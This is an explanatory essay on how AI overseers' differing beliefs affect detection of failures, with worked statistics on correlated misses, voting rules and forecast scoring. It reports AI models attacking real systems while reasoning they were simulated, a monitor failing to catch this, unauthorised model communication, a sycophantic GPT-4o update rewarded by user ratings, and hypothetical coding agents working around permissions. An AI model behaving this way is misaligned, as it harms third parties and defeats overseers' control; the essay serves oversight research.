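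A written agreement about the setup should help as well, though Klein and colleagues give some reason to doubt a common form of it, in which the recipient reports back what he or she has understood. They doubt this would have helped Gary, because Veronica would have mentioned the handouts only if she had already wondered about them, and then she would have asked. They think Gary would have done better to explain that he wanted Dave to be able to run the same session in Vienna. The equivalent for Anthropic would have been to tell Irregular that the models would run without their usual safeguards and must not be able to reach any real system.

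### Anthropic's revised explanation of its models' behaviour

In July, Anthropic also offered an explanation of why the models had attacked real targets. The models had read in their prompts that they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they mostly described what they found as part of it. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' own aims or conduct.

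This explanation was itself an overseer's mental model. If the AI models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated, clear signs that the systems were real should have stopped the attacks.

In a follow-up of 9 September, Anthropic described tests of this prediction. The most worrying results came from Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents. Researchers returned to chosen points in its transcript, altered the evidence it saw, and let it continue many times. One of these points came just before the model committed to a harmful plan. Adding signs there that it was on the real internet raised the share of continuations in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it took steps towards the plan in roughly 45 percent of continuations with or without those signs.

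The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted evidence as coming from a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but something about the course of the run led it to explain the evidence away.

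Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, in which it is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

It also retracted some of the reassurance it had drawn from another of the incidents. In July, it had noted that its most recent model stopped on its own once it identified the target as real. When researchers replayed that transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

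The July explanation was partly right. When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out its original plan, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. However, edited transcripts are an imperfect substitute for the original situation, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

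One of Anthropic's new monitoring programs checks models' reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tested whether the program would have caught the incidents, it missed the one with Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Human overseers who rely on a model's own account could all be misled in the same way.

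### A change that not everyone heard about

Overseers can also start with the same accurate belief and lose it when something changes. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami whose dispatcher noticed thunderstorms ahead. He agreed a new route with the captain and an air traffic control centre, then turned to the thirty or so other planes in his charge. A second control centre later put the flight back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers there knew about the storms. They didn't have complete weather data. The dispatcher did, but he never learned of the change. The plane was trapped behind the storms and circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them.

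The Boeing 737 MAX is a far graver example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was automation but not AI. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), it was part of a system that improves how the plane handles at certain speeds and angles. If a sensor indicated that the plane might stall, MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input (OPB, 2025). It contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in late 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in early 2019, which together killed 346 people.

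Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA briefly, as a system for rare, high-speed conditions. Because Boeing indicated that it would seldom activate, the FAA did not review it in detail. In 2016, during test flights, Boeing enabled MCAS to push the nose down more strongly under some conditions and extended it to lower speeds that occur in normal flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted documents to the FAA detailing the increase in power.

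The FAA's flight-test staff, who were flying the plane, knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they had been unaware of it.

| Group | What they knew about the more powerful MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing | Made the change, but didn't document it for the FAA |
| FAA flight-test staff | Knew about it |
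| FAA certification engineers | Key engineers said they were unaware of it |
| FAA staff responsible for pilot training | Said they were unaware of it |
| Airline pilots | Hadn't heard from Boeing that MCAS existed |

The FAA's structure made this kind of split likely. According to the Justice Department's agreement to defer prosecution of Boeing, the FAA had to decide both whether the plane was airworthy and how much training its pilots would need. Separate groups with different staff and reporting lines made these decisions. The training group compared the new plane with the previous 737 and set a level of extra training from A to E. Level B generally meant a computer course, while level D generally meant sessions in a full flight simulator. A group that didn't know what MCAS could now do was setting the level based on an outdated description of the new plane.

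Soon after the change to MCAS, the FAA approved removing references to the system from the pilots' manuals and training materials. The official who approved the removal told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change to MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Someone who thinks a system will almost never activate can reasonably leave it out of a manual. That decision is much harder to defend for a system that can act in ordinary flight, so the official's outdated belief probably mattered. Pilots then had no accurate picture of MCAS to rely on when it went wrong.

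Nobody at the FAA seems to have realised that its offices understood the plane differently, but some people at Boeing knew. Inside Defense quotes Boeing's statement that the case against it rested on two former employees and their "intentional failure to inform" the FAA's training group about changes to MCAS. In a later agreement, the Justice Department said the company had deceived that group through its employees. The failure was therefore only partly one of coordination. A rule that every overseer must be told of every change does little good if the people responsible for telling them are unwilling to do so.

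The FAA could also have found out from its own flight-test staff, who knew. If they had shared what they knew with the training group before it approved the manuals, the difference would have come out regardless of what Boeing disclosed. But according to the inspector general's 2021 report, as covered by The Columbian, the FAA relied on manufacturers to tell it which changes from earlier aircraft were significant. Boeing hadn't listed MCAS as significant, so FAA staff had no particular reason to discuss it with each other.

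After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed communication gaps between its own certification offices, and between itself and Boeing, among the problems it had to address. According to the same document, the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first accident. Even then, it took more than two months to begin reviewing how it had certified MCAS.

The overseers of a coding agent could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose the agent can at first edit only its own project's files. Shortly before release, the developers let it change settings that other projects share. The evaluation lead tests the new version and knows about the change. But the release manager approved a description that is now out of date, and the monitor's alerts still cover only the project's own files.

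As at the FAA, an accurate observation inside OpenAI may not have reached the people who could have acted on it before the breakout that prompted Anthropic's review. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen as early as late May that its models were communicating without authorisation, but that nobody had escalated the significance of this.

### A disagreement that everyone knew about

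People can discuss a disagreement openly and still settle it wrongly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update.

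The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of tasks. It also did well in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

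The decision-makers knew about both. They considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

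The testers' impression and the test results didn't contradict each other, because users can like a model that is behaving badly. Many will like sycophancy, at least for a while, so a favourable A/B test provided very little evidence about the problem that the testers had half noticed.

Suppose, for illustration, that an update has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault of this kind, and that expert testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty version as about a sound one. Their unease should raise the probability of a fault to 25 percent. If users are equally likely to approve of a faulty version and a sound one, their approval should leave it at 25 percent. But if a faulty version wins approval 90 percent of the time and a sound one only 60 percent, their approval should raise it to about 33 percent. In that case, a good A/B test result is a reason to be slightly more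 suspicious. It could still be valuable evidence that the update is free of other faults, such as being unhelpful or hard to understand.

OpenAI's update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training pushed the model towards answers that users would rate highly. This made the A/B tests a poor check on the training, because they relied partly on the same ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

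OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process didn't include an evaluation that measured it. Such an evaluation would have turned vague unease about the model into a specific claim that someone could test. The testers didn't name the problem either. According to OpenAI, some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. A decision-maker who hears only that a model feels off can't tell whether this is a matter of taste or a sign that the model will encourage someone's delusions. The testers' objection would have been harder to dismiss if they had included a few of the conversations that made them uneasy.

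OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations, and let some users try a version early and comment on it.

People's judgement should not generally override automatic measurements. A rule that always favoured human experts would have improved OpenAI's decision, but it would not have prevented the opposite error, which Anthropic described in its August post. Anthropic's automated monitors had flagged some of its training environments, for instance because a model could cheat in them. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

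OpenAI's judgment of its own decision also relies a good deal on hindsight. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. If testers felt uneasy before most launches, their unease in April was weak evidence and the decision was more defensible than it now looks, but if such unease was rare, ignoring it was a serious error.

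### Why failures alone can't settle the question

All of these cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often differing beliefs lead to failure. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI system releases, the overseers disagree about 600, and six of those fail. They agree about the other 400, and four of those fail. The failure rate is 1 percent in both groups, so disagreement makes no difference. But an investigator who looked only at the ten failures would find disagreement in six of them and might well conclude that it was the leading cause.

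Disagreement is probably very common among releases that go well. Klein and colleagues argue that no amount of procedure or documentation can entirely prevent people from losing common ground, and that team members normally keep noticing and repairing these losses. When someone makes the repair in time and the release goes well, nobody investigates it.

Each failure also had causes largely unrelated to differing beliefs. Anthropic's models behaved recklessly, and its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Boeing's employees concealed information from the regulator. OpenAI's training rewarded the wrong thing.

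False beliefs that everyone shared also helped failures get through. Irregular invented a company name for one of its tests and believed that no real company used it. Its usual background check missed a little-known website with that name, and there is no sign that any of its customers caught the mistake. Several may have had the chance, since ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Meta and OpenAI also traced incidents to Irregular's test environment. At OpenAI, the testers and the people who trusted the metrics disagreed about whether to worry, but neither group had identified sycophancy as the problem. The FAA appears to have accepted Boeing's early view that MCAS would seldom activate. Boeing's safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react to the system, so the FAA's reviewers had little chance to challenge them.

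Agreement within the FAA could have helped pilots only if the shared picture was accurate. If everyone there had known what the flight-test staff knew, the training group could have taken the stronger MCAS into account and might have kept it in the manuals. If everyone had instead shared the certification engineers' outdated picture, pilots would have been no better off, and the agency would have lost its only internal source of correct information.

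Of the three cases, the 737 MAX best supports the idea that differing beliefs can let a failure through, because an independent inspector interviewed the people concerned and established which offices knew about the change. Even there, staff who say that nobody told them have an obvious interest in being believed. The GPT-4o case clearly shows that a company knew of an objection and overrode it, but the only account comes from the company itself, and the objection was vague. Anthropic's case is the weakest example of differing beliefs, since the two firms may well have been wrong about the same thing. They also share the blame and want to go on working together, which gives them a reason to call it a "misunderstanding".

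A better test would include successes as well as failures. A company could record what each overseer expects of every new version before its release, then compare how often versions fail when the overseers agreed and when they disagreed. The comparison would also have to account for difficulty, because overseers are likely to disagree more about systems that are new, complicated or hard to test, and such systems may fail more often whatever anyone believes.

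## When disagreement among overseers improves detection

An overseer who expects different things of a system than her colleagues may catch failures they would all miss. Suppose half of the coding agent's workarounds get past a read-only folder and half get past a rejected password. The evaluation lead misses 5 percent of the folder cases and 35 percent of the password cases. The shift monitor reads the same runs separately, and either overseer can halt a run.

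If the monitor has the same strengths and weaknesses as the lead, both will miss 0.25 percent of the folder cases (0.05 × 0.05) and 12.25 percent of the password cases (0.35 × 0.35), or about 6.3 percent of all workarounds. If the monitor is instead good at passwords and bad at folders, both will miss only 1.75 percent of each kind (0.05 × 0.35). Each overseer misses 20 percent of workarounds in either case, so the second pair lets fewer through only because they make their mistakes on different runs.

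### The chance that both overseers miss a failure

Let *m* be the share of failures that each overseer misses. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a share of *m*². To allow for correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases, give each overseer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation between the two scores, ρ, is the chance that both miss, minus *m*², divided by that variance. Rearranging gives:

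P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2, this gives the following:

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Failures that both miss | Chance that the second overseer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 (opposite strengths, as above) | 1.75% | 9% |
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.14 (same strengths, as above) | 6.25% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Overseers who work separately can't copy each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same ones when they find the same things hard. The lead and the monitor with the same strengths worked separately, and their misses were still correlated because both found passwords hard.

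The best second overseer therefore isn't always the most accurate one. Suppose the company can pair the monitor with either of two people. The first misses 20 percent of failures, as the monitor does, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so 12 percent of failures get past both. The second misses 40 percent, but independently of the monitor, so only 8 percent get past both (0.2 × 0.4). The second person could still be a poor choice if she raises many false alarms.

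None of the agreement studies described earlier measured ρ, but one allows a rough guess. The paid raters in the study by Smith, Guo and colleagues matched the automatic scorer on 75 percent of questions and each other on 68 percent. If the scorer was always right, the correlation between two raters' errors was about 0.15. The true figure may be lower, because the scorer made some mistakes, and this calculation counts a shared error wherever both raters were right and the scorer was wrong. Trained overseers could easily differ from these raters, since people who all learned from the same manual might make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

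### How many flags should trigger action?

A company with three overseers has to decide how many of them must flag a run before someone halts it. Suppose each overseer misses 20 percent of workarounds and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless runs, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, a workaround gets through only when all three miss it (0.2³ = 0.8 percent), but a harmless run continues only when all three clear it. If two flags are required, a workaround gets through when at least two overseers miss it (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 percent).

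The last two columns below assume 10,000 runs a month, of which 100 contain a workaround:

| Rule | Workarounds missed | Harmless runs halted | Missed per month | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 20% | 5% | 20 | 495 |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% | 1 | 1,412 |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 10 | 72 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% | 49 | 1 |

Halting the run on any flag catches nearly ten more workarounds a month than a majority rule, but also raises about 1,340 more false alarms, or 140 for each extra catch. Halting on any flag is worthwhile if missing a workaround is more than 140 times as harmful as halting a harmless run. That is plausible if the agent might be using a stolen password, but less so if it has only edited a copy of a file. The company could also use both rules, so that one flag leads to a closer look and two flags halt the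 run.

To reach a majority decision, two overseers can read every run and call in the third only when they disagree. With these numbers, the third would read just under 10 percent of runs, and the results would be the same as if all three had voted on everything.

These figures get much worse if the overseers share a blind spot. Suppose none of the three recognises one kind of workaround that makes up 10 percent of the total, and each misses about 11 percent of the others. Each still misses 20 percent overall, but if any one flag triggers a halt, together they miss 10.1 percent of workarounds instead of 0.8 percent. Hiring more people with the same blind spot could not bring this below 10 percent, but hiring one person who recognised that kind of workaround could.

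### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is a classic argument for majority voting. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 89.6 percent of the time, in a group of five 94.2 percent, and in a group of eleven 98.8 percent.

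Independence is a strong assumption for people who have the same training and read the same logs. A similar assumption lies behind the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's estimates can be more accurate than an expert's. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual statistical account of this finding requires people's errors to be uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and people to be right on average.

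Condorcet's other condition, that each voter is right more than half of the time, is likely to fail for subtle or unfamiliar misbehaviour. If each overseer recognises only 40 percent of such cases, a majority vote of three will catch 35 percent, fewer than one overseer alone, and majority votes in larger groups will catch even fewer. If one flag is enough, the same three people will catch 78 percent. OpenAI's expert testers gave a minority signal of this kind when they were uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway.

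### Estimating error rates without known answers

An overseer who often flags runs that everyone else clears may be unusually perceptive or just jumpy. Testing the overseer on transcripts with known answers would show which, but such transcripts are scarce. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates from the labels alone. They applied it to anaesthetists' judgments of whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic.

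For overseers who flag or clear transcripts, it would work like this:

1. Give each transcript a provisional answer, such as the majority's label.
2. Treat these answers as correct, and calculate how common workarounds are and how often each overseer misses one or raises a false alarm.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each transcript contains a workaround.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of firm answers, until the numbers stop changing.

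Estimating how common workarounds are and how often each overseer errs, using only the overseers' labels, usually takes at least three overseers. When three people flag or clear the same transcripts, there are eight possible patterns of labels. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100 percent, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: how common workarounds are, and each person's miss rate and false-alarm rate. With two overseers, there are only three independent shares for five unknowns.

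The company can use the results to decide how much weight to give a lone dissenter. Suppose 10 percent of runs contain a workaround and the overseers have the error rates used above. If one flags a run and two clear it, the probability of a workaround is only about 7 percent. But if, according to the method, the person who flagged it raises false alarms on just 0.5 percent of harmless runs, the probability is 44 percent, and the company should probably investigate.

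The method assumes that, given the true answer, overseers make mistakes independently of one another. When overseers share an error, the method can attribute it to the wrong person. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs contain an obvious workaround, which all three overseers flag. In another 50, the agent copies a protected file and edits the copy. The company's rules forbid this, but only the monitor recognises it. All three clear the remaining 850. The monitor has made no mistakes, while the lead and the release manager have each missed a third of the workarounds.

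Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that the lead and the manager make no errors and that the monitor raises false alarms on 5.6 percent of harmless runs. This explanation is wrong, but it fits the labels perfectly, while the right one fits badly because the method assumes that overseers err independently. Two people who independently missed a third of the workarounds would often miss different ones, but the lead and the manager always miss the same ones. More transcripts of the same kind would only increase the weight the method gives to the wrong explanation.

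The method also assumes that every transcript has one correct label. If the monitor calls any unreported change to a test "deception" and the other overseers use the word only when they see an intention to mislead, the monitor hasn't made a factual error. But the method will treat this difference in usage as a high false-alarm rate by the monitor, and may report near certainty about labels that the overseers would still dispute. A company should therefore settle what its labels mean before it calculates error rates.

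### When overseers see each other's answers

Even overseers who start with independent opinions can lose that independence when they learn what their colleagues think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average answer, everyone's answers, or nothing new.

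When students could see other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so the group would have been a less reliable guide to where it lay. The students still became more confident. These effects were weaker for easier questions.

The students never talked to each other, so neither persuasion nor seniority had any effect. In a real meeting, the release manager's rank might strengthen the convergence, but discussion would also let the monitor explain the evidence.

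Seeing other people's answers can still make each person more accurate. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after they had interacted. This is compatible with what Lorenz and colleagues found, because of an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

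squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

Suppose the agent works around a missing permission 10 percent of the time, and the three overseers estimate 2, 7 and 24 percent. Their average estimate is 11 percent, so the group's squared error is 1, while the members' average squared error is 89.7 and the variance of their estimates is 88.7. After comparing answers, they revise their estimates to 8, 11 and 14 percent. The members' average squared error drops to 7 and the variance to 6, but the group's average is still 11 percent and its squared error is still 1.

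If the monitor decides alone when to halt a run, comparing answers has helped, because the monitor's own estimate is now much better. If the company was going to average the three estimates anyway, the comparison has gained it nothing. Unless someone recorded the answers before the overseers compared them, the company also can't see that they ranged from 2 to 24 percent, which it could have taken as a warning.

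Influence can improve a group's estimate too. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total, including the one in Zurich, and found that the effect depended on the first answers. When most of these were low and a few were extremely high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. A few wild guesses can distort a simple average, and giving extra weight to one member usually reduces that distortion, since that member is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. When the first answers followed a bell curve more closely, more equal influence worked better.

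Overseers' estimates of rare behaviour may well have this lopsided shape. If two people say 0.1 percent and a third says 30 percent, the average of about 10 percent comes almost entirely from the third person's estimate, and discussing how that person arrived at it could be valuable. But these experiments all involved numerical estimates. When the task is to notice a workaround in a transcript, one person's unusual answer may be the only correct one, and the case for letting colleagues talk her out of it is much weaker.

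### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between two sources is also weaker evidence than it looks if both rely on the same information. Overlooking this is what economists call correlation neglect. For example, a release manager might read the lead's test report, hear the same conclusion from the monitor, and treat it as a second opinion, even though the monitor's conclusion came from that report.

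*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows when correlation neglect does harm. It models one person who gets advice from an AI system rather than two human overseers, but the mathematics would be the same for advice from a colleague. The person and the adviser each hold a number of clues, and the "overlap" is the share of the adviser's clues that the person already has. A rational person would give less weight to advice that overlaps with what she knows, but someone with complete correlation neglect adds it to her own evidence as if all of it were new.

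Suppose the manager has ten equally informative clues and the monitor has five, four of which the manager already knows. Together they have eleven different clues, so consulting the monitor should make the manager slightly more accurate. But if she counts the four shared clues twice, her judgement is only as good as if she had used about 9.8 clues properly, which is worse than if she hadn't asked. In the model, advice can do this harm when she trusts the adviser fully, ignores the overlap, and already has more than half of the adviser's evidence, unless the adviser adds enough new evidence. If she already has 90 percent of the adviser's evidence, the adviser needs more than 80 percent as much evidence as she has for the advice to help.

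Kong and colleagues also show that distrust can partly make up for correlation neglect, since someone who discounts the advice also discounts the part she has heard before. A manager who routinely discounts her colleagues' agreement may be right to do so, even if she couldn't say how much their evidence overlaps.

MIT's announcement of the study, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), presents this harm as a key finding. The paper's model predicts the harm, but its data don't show it happening. Kong and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. Participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was also small, at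 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama-3.1-8b, far below the level at which the paper's model predicts harm.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that people make this mistake. In its experiment, professional radiologists treated an AI system's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions didn't improve their performance, but contextual information about the case did.

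Overseers probably share much more of their evidence than a person and a chatbot answering exam questions do, because overseers often read the same transcripts, alerts and summaries. If so, a company will gain more from a second overseer who has different evidence than from one who rereads what the first has already read.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a rule for remote biometric identification that depends on how independent two people are. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example is a system that matches faces in camera footage to stored photographs. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation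 using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary skills, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force that July postponed it, along with other duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

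EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These areas include some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

The formula for joint misses also applies here if a "miss" means confirming a false match. If each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches, two independent people will both confirm 4 percent, but with a correlation of 0.5 they will both confirm 12 percent. The second check also increases wrong rejections. If each person wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches, at least one of two independent people will reject 9.75 percent of them.

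The word "separately" presumably means that one person can't simply countersign the other's decision. But the paragraph doesn't require that the two look at different evidence, or that the system's confidence score be hidden from them. Two people who see the same blurred image beside the same stored photograph are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A system that searches a large database returns the faces most similar to the one in the image, so its false matches will often be lookalikes, which are hard for anyone to reject. Both people also know that the system proposed a match, and both may give that too much weight.

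Organisations could make the two checks more independent without any change to the law. One person could compare the faces without seeing the score, while the other used travel or work records to check whether the identified person could have been there at the time. A lookalike might fool the first person, but the resemblance would not affect the records.

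## How to find out what each overseer believes

A company that wants overseers with different blind spots, or wants to catch a disagreement before it does damage, has to know what each overseer expects of the system. Nobody can observe a mental model directly. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, the only ways to measure one are to ask people what they think or infer it from what they do. Both can mislead, because people's reports of their own thinking aren't fully reliable, and what they do also depends on how busy, stressed or tired they are.

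### Forecasts that the company can check

Overseers need a mental model mainly to predict what the system will do, so the most direct method is to ask them for predictions. The company describes specific cases, each overseer privately writes down how likely the system is to behave in a certain way, and the company then runs the system on those cases.

Suppose the coding agent has to edit a file in a read-only folder and has a tool for requesting help. The evaluation lead puts the chance that it stops and asks at 0.9, the shift monitor at 0.6 and the release manager at 0.1. The company runs the case 100 times, and the agent asks in 70 of them.

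A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each run counts as 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all the runs, so lower is better. For the lead:

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

| Overseer | Forecast | Distance from the observed 0.7 | Brier score |
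|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Shift monitor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Release manager | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

If *f* is the forecast and *p* is how often the agent asks, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term, 0.21 here, comes from the agent's own unpredictability, so even someone who knew the exact rate would score 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 would score 0.25, the same as the lead. Overseers have no reason to exaggerate, because one who believes the rate is *q* expects a score of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when the forecast equals *q*.

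The company can also use the same answers to measure similarity, without running anything. The lead's and monitor's answers are 0.3 apart, the monitor's and manager's are 0.5 apart, and the lead's and manager's are 0.8 apart. If all three had answered 0.1, their answers would have been perfectly similar, and each would have scored 0.57.

The cases have to be specific because an overall rate can hide disagreement. The lead might expect the agent to ask in 90 percent of folder cases and 50 percent of password cases, while the monitor expects the reverse. If the two kinds of case were equally common, both would give an overall rate of 70 percent. It also helps to include cases where different explanations of the agent's behaviour lead to different forecasts, such as a run without the tool for requesting help.

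With only a few runs, the less accurate forecaster can get the better score. If the true rate is 70 percent, the monitor's forecast is closer than the lead's, but over 20 runs the lead would still score better about 24 percent of the time and tie about 18 percent of the time. Over 200 runs, the lead would score better only about 5 percent of the time.

Brier scores are also a poor guide to beliefs about rare behaviour. If the agent uses a stolen password in 1 percent of runs, an overseer who says this never happens has an expected score of 0.0100, and one who says 5 percent has an expected score of 0.0115. The first overseer scores slightly better but would probably be worse at watching for stolen passwords. A logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, avoids this problem because "never" receives an infinite penalty once the behaviour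 occurs. It may be simpler to ask overseers how many of the next 10,000 runs will contain the behaviour and compare their answers directly.

Forecasts reveal beliefs only about cases that someone thought of. The agent may also behave differently in a test than in live use, so an overseer who is right about live runs could get a bad score. Once the overseers see that the agent asked in 70 runs out of 100, they will probably revise their beliefs. That's good for oversight, but the company then needs new cases for the next test.

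### What each overseer thinks the others expect

The forecasts show that the lead and the manager disagree, but not whether either of them knows it. To find out, the company can ask each overseer to guess the other two's forecasts as well. Suppose they answer as follows, with each person's own forecast in brackets:

| Who answers | Lead's forecast | Monitor's forecast | Manager's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
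| Evaluation lead | (0.9) | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Shift monitor | 0.9 | (0.6) | 0.5 |
| Release manager | 0.3 | 0.2 | (0.1) |

For each pair, the company compares the actual gap with the gap each person thinks exists. The lead and the manager are 0.8 apart, but the lead thinks the gap is 0.1 and the manager thinks it is 0.2. The monitor knows exactly what the lead expects, while the lead believes they nearly agree.

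Overseers can also think they disagree when they actually agree. Two overseers who both forecast 0.6 might each think the other said 0.1, and might then waste time checking each other's work or stop trusting each other's reports.

People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a team that agrees, someone who assumes that everyone thinks alike will look perceptive. The company should therefore check whether each person's guess about a colleague's forecast is closer to that forecast than the person's own forecast is. The monitor's guess about the lead is much closer, with an error of 0 instead of 0.3. The lead's guess about the manager is only slightly closer, with an error of 0.7 instead of 0.8.

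The number of guesses grows quickly with the size of the team. With ten cases, three overseers would make 60 guesses in total, but ten overseers would make 900. A large team could have each member guess only for the colleagues whose work they rely on.

Questions that ask overseers to guess each other's forecasts are among the most likely to change what they measure. A lead who has to guess the monitor's forecast may realise that the two of them have never discussed it, and go and ask. The company should therefore collect everyone's answers before they can talk to each other.

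### Maps of how ideas connect

According to the 2022 review, researchers who study teams most often measure mental models with "conceptual methods", which ask people how concepts are related. Lim and Klein's army study used one of these methods.

Pathfinder is an algorithm that turns such ratings into a network. It treats closely related concepts as a short distance apart, then removes every direct link that is longer than an indirect route between the same two concepts. In the version researchers use most often, the length of a route is the length of its longest step. Suppose the lead's ratings put "missing permission" at distance 1 from "request for help", "request for help" at distance 2 from "halt", and "missing permission" at distance 4 from "halt". The indirect route has length 2, which is shorter than 4, so Pathfinder removes the direct link between "missing permission" and "halt".

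With five concepts there are ten possible links. Suppose Pathfinder keeps four for the lead and four for the monitor:

| Link | Lead | Monitor |
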